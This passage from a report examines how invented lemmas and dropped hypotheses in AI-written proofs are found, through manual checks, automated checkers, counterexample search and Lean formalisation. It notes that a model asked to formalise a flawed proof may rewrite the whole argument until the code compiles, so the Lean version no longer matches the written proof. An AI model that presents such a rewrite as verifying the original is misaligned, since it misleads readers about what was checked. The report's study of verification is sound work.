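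The strongest models also don't depend on finding counterexamples. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October. Most of the others are proofs of general statements, which no finite number of examples can establish.

### What a fair comparison would require

Models from 2025 were weak in combinatorics on two separate collections of problems. This does not show that combinatorics had the most invented lemmas, and it is unknown whether the models of late 2026 are still weak there. In the June proofs, both kinds of error appeared in discrete and continuous mathematics. Each of the four explanations fits at least one well-documented failure, but none fits all the results.

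To rank fields by these errors, experts would have to label the errors in many proofs from each field. If 10% of a model's proofs in one field failed because of an invented lemma or a dropped hypothesis, and 20% did in another, reliably detecting the difference would take about 200 proofs per field, each of a different problem. Ten fields would require 2,000 proofs. QEDBench's evaluators took about 45 minutes per proof, so reading each proof once at that pace would take 1,500 hours. That is about one and a half times what QEDBench required, so the study is feasible for coursework proofs, but research proofs would take far longer.

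The choice of problems would matter as much as their number. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) samples conjectures at random from recent papers instead of asking mathematicians to pick suitable ones. Sampling separately within each field would give every field enough problems without screening out the ones models find easy. For each failed proof, experts would record which claim broke it, whether that claim was an invented lemma or a misapplied theorem, and whether the rest of the proof depended on it. A second expert should label some of the same proofs independently, because specialists in different fields may disagree about which conditions an author can leave unstated.

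## How can these errors be found?

To find an invented lemma or a dropped hypothesis, a reader has to write down what the proof leaves out, such as the full list of a theorem's conditions, and compare it with the argument. Several automated checkers work the same way. One of the best-documented checkers still missed about a third of the errors that referees had found in research proofs from June 2026.

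### A procedure for a human reader

Most unexplained steps in a proof are harmless. A step needs attention if the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not supply the missing justification by standard methods. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses these two criteria in its checker, OSVerify, and people can apply them too.

The rest of the work goes into four tasks:

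1. List every theorem that the proof uses, including those it doesn't name. Exchanging a limit and an integral counts as using a theorem.
2. Copy out the conditions of each theorem from a textbook or the original paper.
3. Next to each condition, write the number of the line that proves it. A blank marks a possible dropped hypothesis.
4. Look up the source of each lemma that the proof doesn't prove. If the source doesn't contain the lemma, try to refute it.

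Copying the conditions from the original is important because authors often restate theorems inaccurately. Ward's *Proofreader* describes an AI tool that compares restated theorems with their sources and looks for missing assumptions and stronger conclusions. In its proof about the heat equation, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro strengthened a theorem's conclusion by changing "almost every starting state" to "every starting state".

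For the fourth task, it helps to start with extreme cases, such as a quantity equal to zero or the simplest object the lemma allows. The constant function 1 was enough to refute o3's statement about cutting off bounded functions.

Another test is to change the scale. Submission 4D, the answer by the Princeton harness Momus to Guth's problem about maps between boxes, fails this test. Suppose a map from one box to another doesn't increase the area of any surface. If we enlarge both boxes by a factor *t*, the enlarged map has the same property, because areas in both boxes grow by *t*². The problem's assumptions therefore hold at every scale or at none, and so must a correct conclusion.

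Guth's own inequalities pass this check because the exponents add up to the same number on both sides. In the two false inequalities at the start of submission 4D, the left side scales as *t*⁴ and the right side as *t*⁵, so each inequality fails for very large or very small *t*, depending on its direction. A reader can find these errors by adding exponents, without knowing the geometry.

A third test is whether the lemma would prove too much. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's comparison lemma for the weighted coins would have implied a form of an open conjecture, so it can't be a routine fact from the literature, though it could still be true. The same test applies to whole proofs. If a proof never uses one of the problem's assumptions, it should also work without that assumption, so a reader can drop the assumption and look for a case where the conclusion fails.

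### A worked example

The following proof is short enough to check completely.

> **Claim.** Suppose that *f* is twice differentiable for *x* ≥ 1, that |*f*″| never exceeds some constant *B*, and that *f*(*x*) → 0 as *x* → ∞. Then *f*′(*x*) → 0.
>
> 1. Since *f*(*x*) → 0, the ratio *f*(*x*)/*x* also tends to 0.
> 2. By L'Hôpital's rule, *f*(*x*)/*x* has the same limit as *f*′(*x*)/1.
> 3. So *f*′(*x*) → 0.

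The proof uses one substantial theorem, L'Hôpital's rule, which has these conditions:

| Condition | Where the proof establishes it |
|---|---|
| Numerator and denominator are differentiable | Given for *f*, and clear for *x* |
| The denominator tends to infinity and its derivative is never 0 | Clear for *x* |
| The ratio of the derivatives has a limit | Nowhere |

The last condition says that *f*′(*x*) has a limit, which is most of what the proof was supposed to show.

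The proof also never uses the bound on *f*″, so it would apply equally well to sin(*x*²)/*x*. This function tends to 0, but its derivative, 2 cos(*x*²) − sin(*x*²)/*x*², keeps oscillating between values near 2 and −2, so the three lines would prove a false statement.

Suppose the author responds with a different proof, based on a lemma: "It is well known that if |*f*| ≤ *A* and |*f*″| ≤ *B* for all *x* ≥ *a*, then |*f*′| ≤ 4*AB* there." The claim would follow, because we can make *A* as small as we like by choosing a large enough *a*.

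Stretching a graph horizontally refutes this lemma, but checking extreme cases does not. The function sin *x* has *A* = *B* = 1 and a maximum slope of 1, which is below the lemma's bound of 4. Stretched by a factor of 10, it becomes sin(*x*/10), with *A* = 1, *B* = 0.01 and a maximum slope of 0.1, which is above the lemma's bound of 0.04. In the extreme cases *A* = 0 and *B* = 0, the lemma holds because *f*′ = 0. If *A* = 0, then *f* is 0 everywhere. If *B* = 0, the graph is a straight line, which has to be horizontal because it is bounded.

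The failed test also suggests a repair. Stretching by *t* divides the slope by *t* but divides *AB* by *t*², so the bound should involve √(*AB*). Taylor's theorem gives *f*(*x* + *h*) = *f*(*x*) + *hf*′(*x*) + ½*h*²*f*″(*c*) for some *c* between *x* and *x* + *h*, and therefore

> |*f*′(*x*)| ≤ 2*A*/*h* + *Bh*/2.

If *A* and *B* are positive, choosing *h* = 2√(*A*/*B*) makes the right side 2√(*AB*). This tends to 0 as *A* does, so the claim is true. The invented lemma was false, but a competent reader could replace it.

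### Asking a model to check its own proof

The simplest way to automate such a check is to ask the model that wrote the proof to review it. Guo and colleagues tried this in 2025 with prompts aimed at particular types of error. One prompt asked for a step-by-step review after the proof, and another added the demand for rigour described earlier. The table shows the percentage of correct proofs.

| Model | No review | Step-by-step review | Review and demand for rigour |
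|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 24.5 | 24 | 29 |
| o4-mini | 21 | 24.5 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May | 37 | 36 | 37.5 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that prompting models to reflect on error types is not enough. The largest gain was 4.5 points, or nine of the 200 problems, and they picked the most successful prompt for each school level after seeing the results. Even then, the three models proved only 27% to 42% of the statements.

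As Guo and colleagues describe them, the prompts asked for review and rigour in general, not for a list of each theorem's conditions, so the experiment doesn't test the procedure above. Its models are also more than a year old. But in the later experiment, a fresh verifier found faults that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed in its own work, which is a reason to run the check in a separate session.

### Searching for stock phrases

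Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built an external check, called a premise audit, and ran it on their eight Gemini 2.5 Flash proofs. A program searches the text for phrases such as "well-known", "standard argument", "clearly" and "follows immediately". It flags each sentence that contains one and sends it, with about 300 characters of context, to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This model confirms the flag only if the sentence makes a nontrivial claim that the proof depends on and the context contains neither a proof nor a citation for it.

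The search flagged six sentences. The second model confirmed five, and a formatting error prevented a verdict on the sixth. All five confirmed flags were right according to a human reading of the proofs, but they came from only four of the eight proofs, and all eight were flawed.

The audit missed the four proofs with silent errors. Two are the proofs described earlier, with the binomial formula and the twisted integral. The other two applied classical results from algebraic topology in a setting those results don't cover. None of the proofs used a stock phrase where it went wrong.

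Checking citations would not have helped much either. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee extracted 22 citations from the eight proofs and matched 16 of them to papers on a preprint server. They could not confirm that any of the other six was fabricated. In the proofs about random fields, the false claims had no citation at all. In the twisted-integral proof, the cited work was real, but its theorem did not apply. The citation check tests whether a paper exists, but not whether the theorem's conditions hold. The matching was also loose, and once accepted a paper on gravitational waves because one of its authors shared a surname with a cited mathematician.

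A check that reads the cited paper can catch more errors, and could have exposed the "Quoted Theorem" in the answer to Guth's problem. But this is hard to do reliably. Abouzaid and colleagues saw many citation failures in the June round of First Proof, even though the harnesses tried to check their citations.

For silent errors, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee propose a second pass that compares the conditions of each named theorem with the situation in the proof. They did not build it, but they estimate that it would have caught three of the four missed proofs. The fourth, which involves the binomial formula, names no theorem for the pass to check.

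The sample is too small to say how well the audit would work elsewhere. An audit that catches four of eight flawed proofs could plausibly have a long-run catch rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Every flag the audit raised was correct, but all eight proofs contained the error, so the test couldn't show how often the audit would flag a sound proof. One of the researchers was the only human reader, so no one independently checked the verdicts.

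### Splitting a proof into modules

The second pass that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee propose resembles part of a more ambitious method. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a model rewrite a proof as a set of modules in ordinary language. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. The method has five steps:

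1. A model rewrites the proof. Its instructions forbid it to repair or strengthen the argument.
2. The model compares the rewritten version with the original and corrects any differences.
3. The model checks each module separately. It may assume that the other modules are correct, but whenever a module uses another's conclusion, it must have established that module's premises first.
4. A further call to the model reviews the reported errors, discards trivial or mistaken ones, and gives a verdict.
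5. The whole process runs several times, and any error found in one run counts.

The third step can expose a dropped hypothesis. In the false proof that every continuous function on (0, 1) is bounded above, a module for the extreme value theorem would list "the interval is closed and bounded" among its premises. The module that applies the theorem to (0, 1) would have to establish this premise, which is false because (0, 1) is not closed.

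Barkallah and colleagues give an example from an olympiad solution, which proved early on that a set never contains both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as though it meant that all nonzero members of the set had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement and not the second. In a long proof, the two statements may be pages apart, but a checker working on the later module sees them together.

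The modules also keep each check short, which helps because models tend to perform worse as their input grows. Among the competition proofs, longer ones did not have longer module checks.

The translation is the weak point, because if the rewriting model omits a condition from a cited theorem, the checker will compare the proof with the wrong theorem. For research proofs, the researchers also told the checker to search the web for cited definitions, confirm that the proof used each cited result correctly, and look for counterexamples. They gave the same instructions to a plain grader, which read the whole proof at once, so these extra checks don't explain the difference between the checker and the grader.

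Barkallah and colleagues used three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Material | Known errors | Checking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | 200 AI-written proofs for competition problems | Expert labels on all 1,860 steps | GPT-5.4 mini |
| ArxivMathGradingBench | 100 research papers | 109 errors that the authors disclosed in later versions | GPT-5.4 mini |
| FirstProofGradingBench | 16 AI-written solutions from First Proof's June round | 24 errors from the referees' reports | GPT-5.5 |

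On Hard2Verify, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the modular method raised 28% fewer false alarms. On the research papers, both missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs, although the modular method missed fewer. Both also reported several errors per paper that the authors had not disclosed. Some of these may be real, so true precision could be higher than measured.

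In a single run on the First Proof solutions, the modular method had 66% recall and 77% precision, while the plain grader had 54% recall and 76% precision. With repeated runs, the modular method's recall rose to 71%, but the plain grader's hardly changed.

Of this method's results, those on First Proof bear most directly on invented lemmas, but they cover only 24 errors. The method's recall was 66%, so it found about 16 of them, compared with about 13 for the plain grader. The researchers excluded one of the four systems, whose proofs each contained many errors, and every solution on which the referees disagreed, so the remaining errors may be easier to identify than most. The recall figures also depend on a model's decisions about whether reported errors matched those in the referees' reports. The 24 errors include at least one bare assertion, about matroids, and one incorrect definition,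 but Barkallah and colleagues do not report recall by type of error.

The method takes much more computation than plain grading. A solution in Hard2Verify has about ten modules, so each run takes about ten checks in addition to the rewriting and the final review, while plain grading takes one call. Leaving out the comparison with the original proof cuts the computation by roughly a quarter and makes the results only slightly worse, but without the final review the method does worse than plain grading.

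Much of the improvement seems to come from writing out the premises, since dividing the work into many small checks is not enough to explain it. When the model judged each original step separately, with the full solution in view but no rewriting, it needed six runs, or about 56 calls, to match the recall of one plain call. Mahdavi and colleagues also found that judging proofs step by step did not improve performance.

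### Repeating the check

In pessimistic verification, a single reported error is enough to reject a proof. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes three versions, the simplest of which runs the same check several times in parallel.

Running several checks and rejecting a proof if any of them reports an error catches more errors than a single check, but it also rejects more sound proofs. Suppose a check catches a certain error 40% of the time and wrongly rejects a sound proof 10% of the time. Eight independent checks would catch the error with probability 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%, but they would also reject the sound proof with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

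Nie and colleagues ran 16 checks per solution with each of two models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini. On solutions from the Putnam competition and from First Proof, the strict rule always rejected more than a tenth of the valid solutions. This makes it a poor filter when correct proofs are rare and valuable, but it may suit an author who wants to see every possible objection before publication.

A looser rule rejects a proof only if the share of negative verdicts passes a threshold. Adding votes soon stopped improving this rule. With gpt-oss-120b, it rejected about 36% of flawed First Proof solutions at both 16 and 64 votes. More votes give a more precise estimate of how often a model objects to a proof, but they don't improve its objections.

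OSVerify instead separates finding errors from confirming them, on the idea that confirming a specific error is easier. A model first looks for errors in the whole solution and then in smaller and smaller parts of it, always with the full text available. In a second prompt, a model classifies each proposed error separately as nonexistent, minor or substantial. This classification is repeated, and OSVerify rejects the solution if any one error receives enough votes for "substantial".

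The table shows the percentage of flawed solutions that each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b, when it could reject at most 5% of the valid ones.

| Test set | Voting with a threshold | OSVerify | OSVerify with further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 38 | 70 | 90 |
| Hard2Verify | 69 | 85 | 83 |
| First Proof, both batches | 36 | 58 | 62 |

Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions that they used for testing, which favours every method in the table. In a separate test on the Putnam solutions, they set the threshold in advance on other problems. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 flawed solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones, whereas voting rejected no solutions at all. They ran no such test on First Proof, where the 5% limit lets a method reject only one of 35 valid solutions.

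The researchers deliberately used weak models for these tests. With stronger ones, OSVerify found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed it. Nie and colleagues do not say how many false alarms OSVerify raised on research papers.

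### Training a checker

The last column of the table gives results after reinforcement learning on 1,687 proposed errors, which rewarded the model for correctly judging whether an error was serious enough to reject the solution. Training helped most on Putnam solutions, which resemble much of the training data. When the checker was not allowed to reject any valid solution, training raised the share of flawed solutions it rejected from 0% to 86% for Putnam, but only from 50% to 58% for First Proof.

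Mahdavi and colleagues' experiment with a trained grader is a reason for some caution about such gains. After training, 54% of the olympiad proofs that the grader accepted were correct, but the same model reached 58% without training when given a stricter prompt. Training with that stricter prompt lowered the figure to 50%. A research group that compared its trained checker only with a badly prompted, untrained one would overestimate the benefit of training.

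The test data can also mislead. In one collection of graded proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that ignores the mathematics. It rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", accepts any other proof if the text contains a line of three hyphens, and rejects the rest. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often failed at geometry and the models that wrote the most correct proofs often separated sections with hyphens. A checker trained on such data could learn these patterns instead of how to check hypotheses.

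Xu and colleagues trained models to judge whether a lemma's preconditions hold, which is closer to the problem of dropped hypotheses. But they tested this on isolated pairs of lemmas and statements, not as a checker for whole proofs.

### Searching for counterexamples

A checker's objection can be wrong, but anyone can verify a good counterexample. Nie and colleagues give one to a claim in a model's solution to a Hard2Verify problem. In the problem, a large rectangle is divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. The claim was that every cut must then run all the way across, so that the pieces form parallel strips.

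A square of side 2 refutes this if its top half is one rectangle and its bottom half is cut into two squares of side 1. The vertical cut ends at the centre of the large square, which is a corner of both small squares but only a point on the bottom edge of the upper rectangle. No three pieces share a corner, and the pieces are not parallel strips.

The benchmark's expert annotators had marked this solution as valid. When Nie and colleagues re-examined the 42 solutions with that label, they found five were invalid, and a human expert agreed. Another of the five relied on a nonexistent theorem, which gave a probability of ½ where the correct value is about ⅓. A checker that objected to these solutions would have lost points under the original labels.

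Ward's tool, Proofreader, automates the search for counterexamples. When it flags a result as possibly false, it starts a separate session that is given only the statement and a rough idea for a counterexample. That session writes and runs Python code to look for a concrete one. Another session argues for the result on the author's behalf, and a third decides between the two sides. Proofreader also checks separately whether a result is true and whether its proof is sound.

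In the one confirmed case, Proofreader found a missing condition in a human-written paper about scheduling computer jobs. For each pair of jobs on one processor, the paper used two variables, one for each order, and required their sum to be at most 1 when it should have been exactly 1. With both variables set to 0, neither job comes first, and the constraints that keep the jobs from overlapping have no effect. Proofreader's counterexample had two jobs that each take 3 units of time and are due at time 5. One of them cannot finish before time 6, but the paper's method accepted the schedule. The author has acknowledged the flaw. Ward gives no overall accuracy figures, because experts have not yet confirmed the tool's other findings.

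If the search finds nothing, Proofreader classifies the result as probably true and goes back to looking for the invalid step in the proof. This is sensible for scheduling problems but riskier for lemmas that small examples cannot test.

Mathematicians can also search for counterexamples while they are still developing a proof. Liu (2026), in *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps*, describes a proof developed this way with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each step of the walk rotates *n*-dimensional space by a random angle in the plane of two randomly chosen coordinate axes. Earlier work had given an upper bound proportional to *n*² log *n* on the number of steps needed to make the combined rotation almost uniformly random, and Liu's proof removes the logarithm.

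The main work took about three days, followed by a day of repairs and auditing. Several AI agents worked in parallel on separate parts of the problem. Some searched for counterexamples to proposed lemmas, and the project dropped several strengthened claims after counterexamples turned up. Where an argument came down to a finite calculation, the agents repeated it exactly. The finished paper has a table of what each stage of the proof depends on, which helps readers find the claims that the rest of the proof relies on.

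Liu doesn't report how many lemmas the agents tested or refuted, so readers can't tell from the paper how many false lemmas such a search would miss. Liu treated agreement among the agents as a reason to check further, not as proof. When the paper appeared in August 2026, Liu had reviewed the overall argument, but humans had not finished checking several technical parts line by line.

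## Does a computer-checked proof remove these errors?

Computer checking largely removes these errors from the proof itself. A program checks every step of a formal proof, so the proof can't apply a theorem without showing that its conditions hold, or use an unproved lemma as if it were known. But the program doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, or whether the prose published alongside it is correct.

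In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) calls Lean the most popular formal language among mathematicians. Its library, Mathlib, has more than two million lines and covers most undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of graduate mathematics.

### How Lean enforces a theorem's conditions

A theorem in Lean works like a function in a computer program. Its inputs are the objects it concerns and a proof of each hypothesis, and its output is a proof of the conclusion. Mathlib's extreme value theorem, for instance, takes a function, a set, and proofs that the set is compact and nonempty and that the function is continuous on it. To apply the theorem to 1/*x* on (0, 1), an author would have to supply a proof that (0, 1) is compact. No such proof exists, so the file does not compile.

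A small part of Lean, the kernel, makes the final check. De Moura's *Lean* (2026) points out that other programs can recheck the exported proof. This is useful because Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let an invalid proof through. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog about Lean, mentions the bug but still treats Lean code as an important signal, provided someone tests the code first.

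### Exchanging a sum and an integral

The isoperimetric inequality says that a closed curve of length *L* encloses an area of at most *L*²/(4π), the area inside a circle of that length. Samarakkody (2026), in *Formalizing the Classical Isoperimetric Inequality in the Two-Dimensional Case*, translated a 1902 proof by Adolf Hurwitz into Lean. Hurwitz's proof uses sums of waves:

> *S*(*x*) = Σ (*aₙ* cos *nx* + *bₙ* sin *nx*)

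One step needs the integral of *S* from −π to π to be 0. Each wave has integral 0, so it is tempting to integrate term by term and add up the zeros. The Lean theorem that permits this has two conditions, which Samarakkody labels hF_int and hF_sum:

- hF_int: each term is integrable on the interval;
- hF_sum: the integrals of the terms' absolute values have a finite sum.

The first condition holds because the waves are continuous. The second holds if the sum of |*aₙ*| + |*bₙ*| over all *n* is finite, because the *n*th wave never exceeds |*aₙ*| + |*bₙ*| in absolute value.

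The tall, narrow rectangles from earlier show why the second condition matters. Let *fₙ* equal *n* on (0, 1/*n*) and 0 elsewhere, and let *gₙ* = *fₙ*₊₁ − *fₙ*. Every *gₙ* has integral 1 − 1 = 0, so the integrals add up to 0. But the first *n* functions add up to *fₙ*₊₁ − *f*₁, which tends to −1 at every point of (0, 1), and the integral of −1 over that interval is −1. Each *gₙ* is integrable, so hF_int holds. The integral of |*gₙ*| is 2/(*n* + 1), and the sum of these integrals is infinite, so hF_sum fails.

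As with dominated convergence, the condition can fail even when the exchange gives the right answer, for example when *aₙ* = 1/*n* and every *bₙ* is 0.

Samarakkody's lemma lists the two conditions as hypotheses rather than proving them, and the larger theorem that uses the lemma lists them too. An author can postpone proving a condition this way, but the condition stays in the statement, and anyone who applies the result has to show that it holds.

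### What happens to an invented lemma

Suppose an author wants to show that there are arbitrarily large primes by using the false lemma from the start of this report, that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every *n*. Lean will not accept a proof of the lemma, so the author has three ways to continue.

The author can write the keyword "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean then accepts the lemma with a warning, and it also accepts everything that depends on the lemma. The author can also declare the lemma an axiom. This is dangerous because the lemma contradicts the fact that 1,681 is 41 × 41, and any statement follows from a contradiction, including 0 = 1. The command "#print axioms" reveals both methods by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the one that "sorry" uses.

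The third option is to make the lemma a hypothesis of the theorem: "If *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime, then there are arbitrarily large primes." This statement is true and has a complete proof, so the command lists nothing unusual. Only someone who reads the statement will see the condition. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's "Quoted Theorem" could enter a formal proof this way, as a hypothesis that amounts to the conclusion.

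Samarakkody uses the third option for a step that is true. Parseval's theorem, another ingredient of Hurwitz's proof, relates the integral of *S*² to the sum of the squares of the coefficients. The main part of the theorem is the equation

> ∫*S*² = π Σ (*aₙ*² + *bₙ*²).

The Lean version takes this equation as a hypothesis, called h_int_sq, instead of deriving it. Samarakkody discloses this, but a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted "Parseval's theorem" would think Lean had checked more than it did.

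*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the main files for OpenAI's ten results from August contain no "sorry" and rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Xena gives an example of a missing condition in a statement. The following looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

> For all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

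In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. The statement compiles but can't be proved, so people discover the missing condition as soon as they try to prove the theorem.

An extra condition is harder to notice. If we require *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive and *n* to be a multiple of 4, the statement becomes a special case that Fermat could prove in the 17th century. Lean would accept that proof, and the file could still be named "FermatsLastTheorem". In general, a missing condition makes a statement stronger and often false, while an extra one makes it weaker and easier to prove. A successful proof is therefore good evidence against missing conditions, but not against extra ones.

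The same applies to definitions. Samarakkody's Lean definition is supposed to describe curves with a *continuous* derivative, but it only requires that a derivative exists. For example, the function *x*² sin(1/*x*), with value 0 at 0, has a derivative everywhere, but that derivative is not continuous at 0. This slip is harmless because the results cover more curves than intended.

How hard it is to check a statement depends on the definitions behind it. OpenAI's October results include a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistake. By contrast, Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib.

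The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed to state the theorem are in around 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. In November, the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. According to the post, the strongest evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is a good argument against many errors, because if the definition of one exceptional group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a definition so broad that it fitted every simple group would make the theorem trivial, and only someone who read the definitions would notice.

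### Missing conditions in the *Annals of Mathematics*

Some published theorems also lack conditions. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote Lean statements, without proofs, for the main results of 50 papers published in this leading journal since 2020. They wrote the statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for errors, partly by testing special cases and trying to disprove the statements.

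The models found nothing of mathematical significance in 32 papers. In seven, the printed theorem was false because an assumption was missing. The researchers call these assumptions mostly trivial, and their list of slips, which includes a few that people found, bears this out:

- A theorem by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao needs a set to be nonempty.
- A theorem by Bhargava about polynomials of degree *n* needs *n* to be at least 3.
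- An inequality by Frankston, Kahn, Narayanan and Park has a factor log *ℓ*, where *ℓ* is a whole number. If *ℓ* = 1, the factor is 0, and the inequality would make a positive number at most 0.

In a fourth example, a dropped hypothesis affects the proof as well as the statement. In a published paper by Park and Pham, the last step of the proof derives a contradiction from the inequality *E* ≥ *cE*, where *c* is greater than 1 and *E* is an average. The inequality is not a contradiction if *E* is 0 or infinite, and the theorem does not exclude these cases. A specialist can repair the proof by adding the condition 0 < *E* < ∞.

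In the remaining 11 papers, the models found mistakes in the Lean statements. So more than a fifth of the statements were wrong, even though experts had written and reviewed them. Browning and colleagues fixed these mistakes before releasing the collection, and nobody had reported any more by the time they wrote. By the start of October, *Formal Conjectures*, a much larger collection, had 3,604 statements and had needed 511 such fixes.

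The translation into Lean can expose missing conditions, but it can also introduce new errors. The proofs that people later supplied were a further check. By 2 October, about six weeks after the release, 40 of the 50 statements had accepted formal proofs, so a missing condition that makes the theorem false is no longer a concern for those 40.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

Leech and colleagues reported on 10 October that 42% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts from October came with Lean proofs. Xena put the share at around 45% on 12 November, but the two figures probably measure different things.

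Xena counts papers with *some* Lean code, and 45% of 722 is about 325. Leech and colleagues count *complete* Lean proofs, apparently as a share of the 372 problems, which would make about 156. This is close to the 162 verified manuscripts (22% of the 722) that Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) had reported two days earlier. On this reading, the similar percentages would be a coincidence. OpenAI may also have added code between October and November.

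Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suspects the same of the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis. Excluding these 38 leaves about 252 theorems, or 35% of 722. This may be why Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* put the share of results with formal proofs at about a third.

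For the rest, Xena lists four questions to ask before calling a theorem correct because of its Lean code. The first is whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper, and the second is whether the code compiles. Compiling can be a serious obstacle. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. Compiling it took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. As of mid-November, nobody had answered all four questions for many of the October papers, although the blog's author sees no reason to expect failures.

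If the answers are all yes, the formal theorem is true, but the paper's other claims need their own evidence. When OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026, Lean checked the theorem that one particular counterexample exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the six manuscripts make further claims, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

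### When the prose and the Lean proof differ

Even if the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one, so a successful check does not show that the written proof is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example. It is true that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1, but the paper's deliberately false proof factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0, the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

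They then turned to OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. They argue that the written proof differs from the Lean proof, so the Lean proof does not show that the written one is right. They make no claim about whether it is, and they do not dispute the theorem, since Lean has checked it.

One difference is in a lemma about functions on a torus. The lemma reverses a differentiation and bounds the first *m* derivatives of the result. The written version uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the original function. The closest Lean version is weaker because it uses *m* + 5.

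The written count can be checked in a few lines. If the function has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its wave of frequency *k* has a height of at most about |*k*|⁻⁽*ᵐ*⁺⁴⁾. Differentiating *m* times multiplies this by |*k*|*ᵐ*, and reversing the differentiation multiplies it by at most one more factor of |*k*|, according to another bound in OpenAI's paper. This leaves |*k*|⁻³. The number of frequencies of size about *r* is proportional to *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of *r* × *r*⁻³ = *r*⁻², which is finite. Given the other bound, four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof needs one more because it uses a cruder sum with exponent 4, so the mismatch is not a sign of a mistake.

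The second difference is in the proof that two solutions must be equal. The written proof bounds a certain integral for *almost every* time, using a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof doesn't use that theorem and gets a different bound, with a term that the written one lacks. It also proves that the integral varies continuously with time, so its bound holds for *every* time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's heat-equation proof failed because it lacked a similar step from "almost every" to "every", but the written proof here claims only "almost every".

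Bastounis and colleagues explain how a Lean proof can come to differ from the written one. The model uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean code until it compiles. It can make the code compile by repairing an error or by replacing the whole argument, so the Lean version may lack a mistake that remains in the paper.

They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than predicting whether a computer program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do in every case. This claim is about the worst case, so people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code. The three researchers did this for two estimates, though they found the work delicate and slow.

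OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. It describes the code as containing formalisations of "the results presented in" its papers, which is weaker than promising that each written step has a Lean counterpart. On that reading, the differences do not contradict OpenAI's description. The main theorem is safe to cite, but a reader cannot rely on the Lean version to support the lemma as printed, with four extra derivatives.

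Readers also want to understand why a result is true, and they need the prose for that. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this an appeal to authority. He would not claim to *know* them without studying the argument.

### Cost and library coverage

Formalising a research proof used to take years. Peter Scholze proposed a formal check of one of his own theorems in December 2020, and a team finished it in July 2022 (Lee, 2026, *(auto)formalization, but why*). AI models have made this much faster. Anthropic's system took 11 days to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and Quanta Magazine reports that by November the same task took 30 hours.

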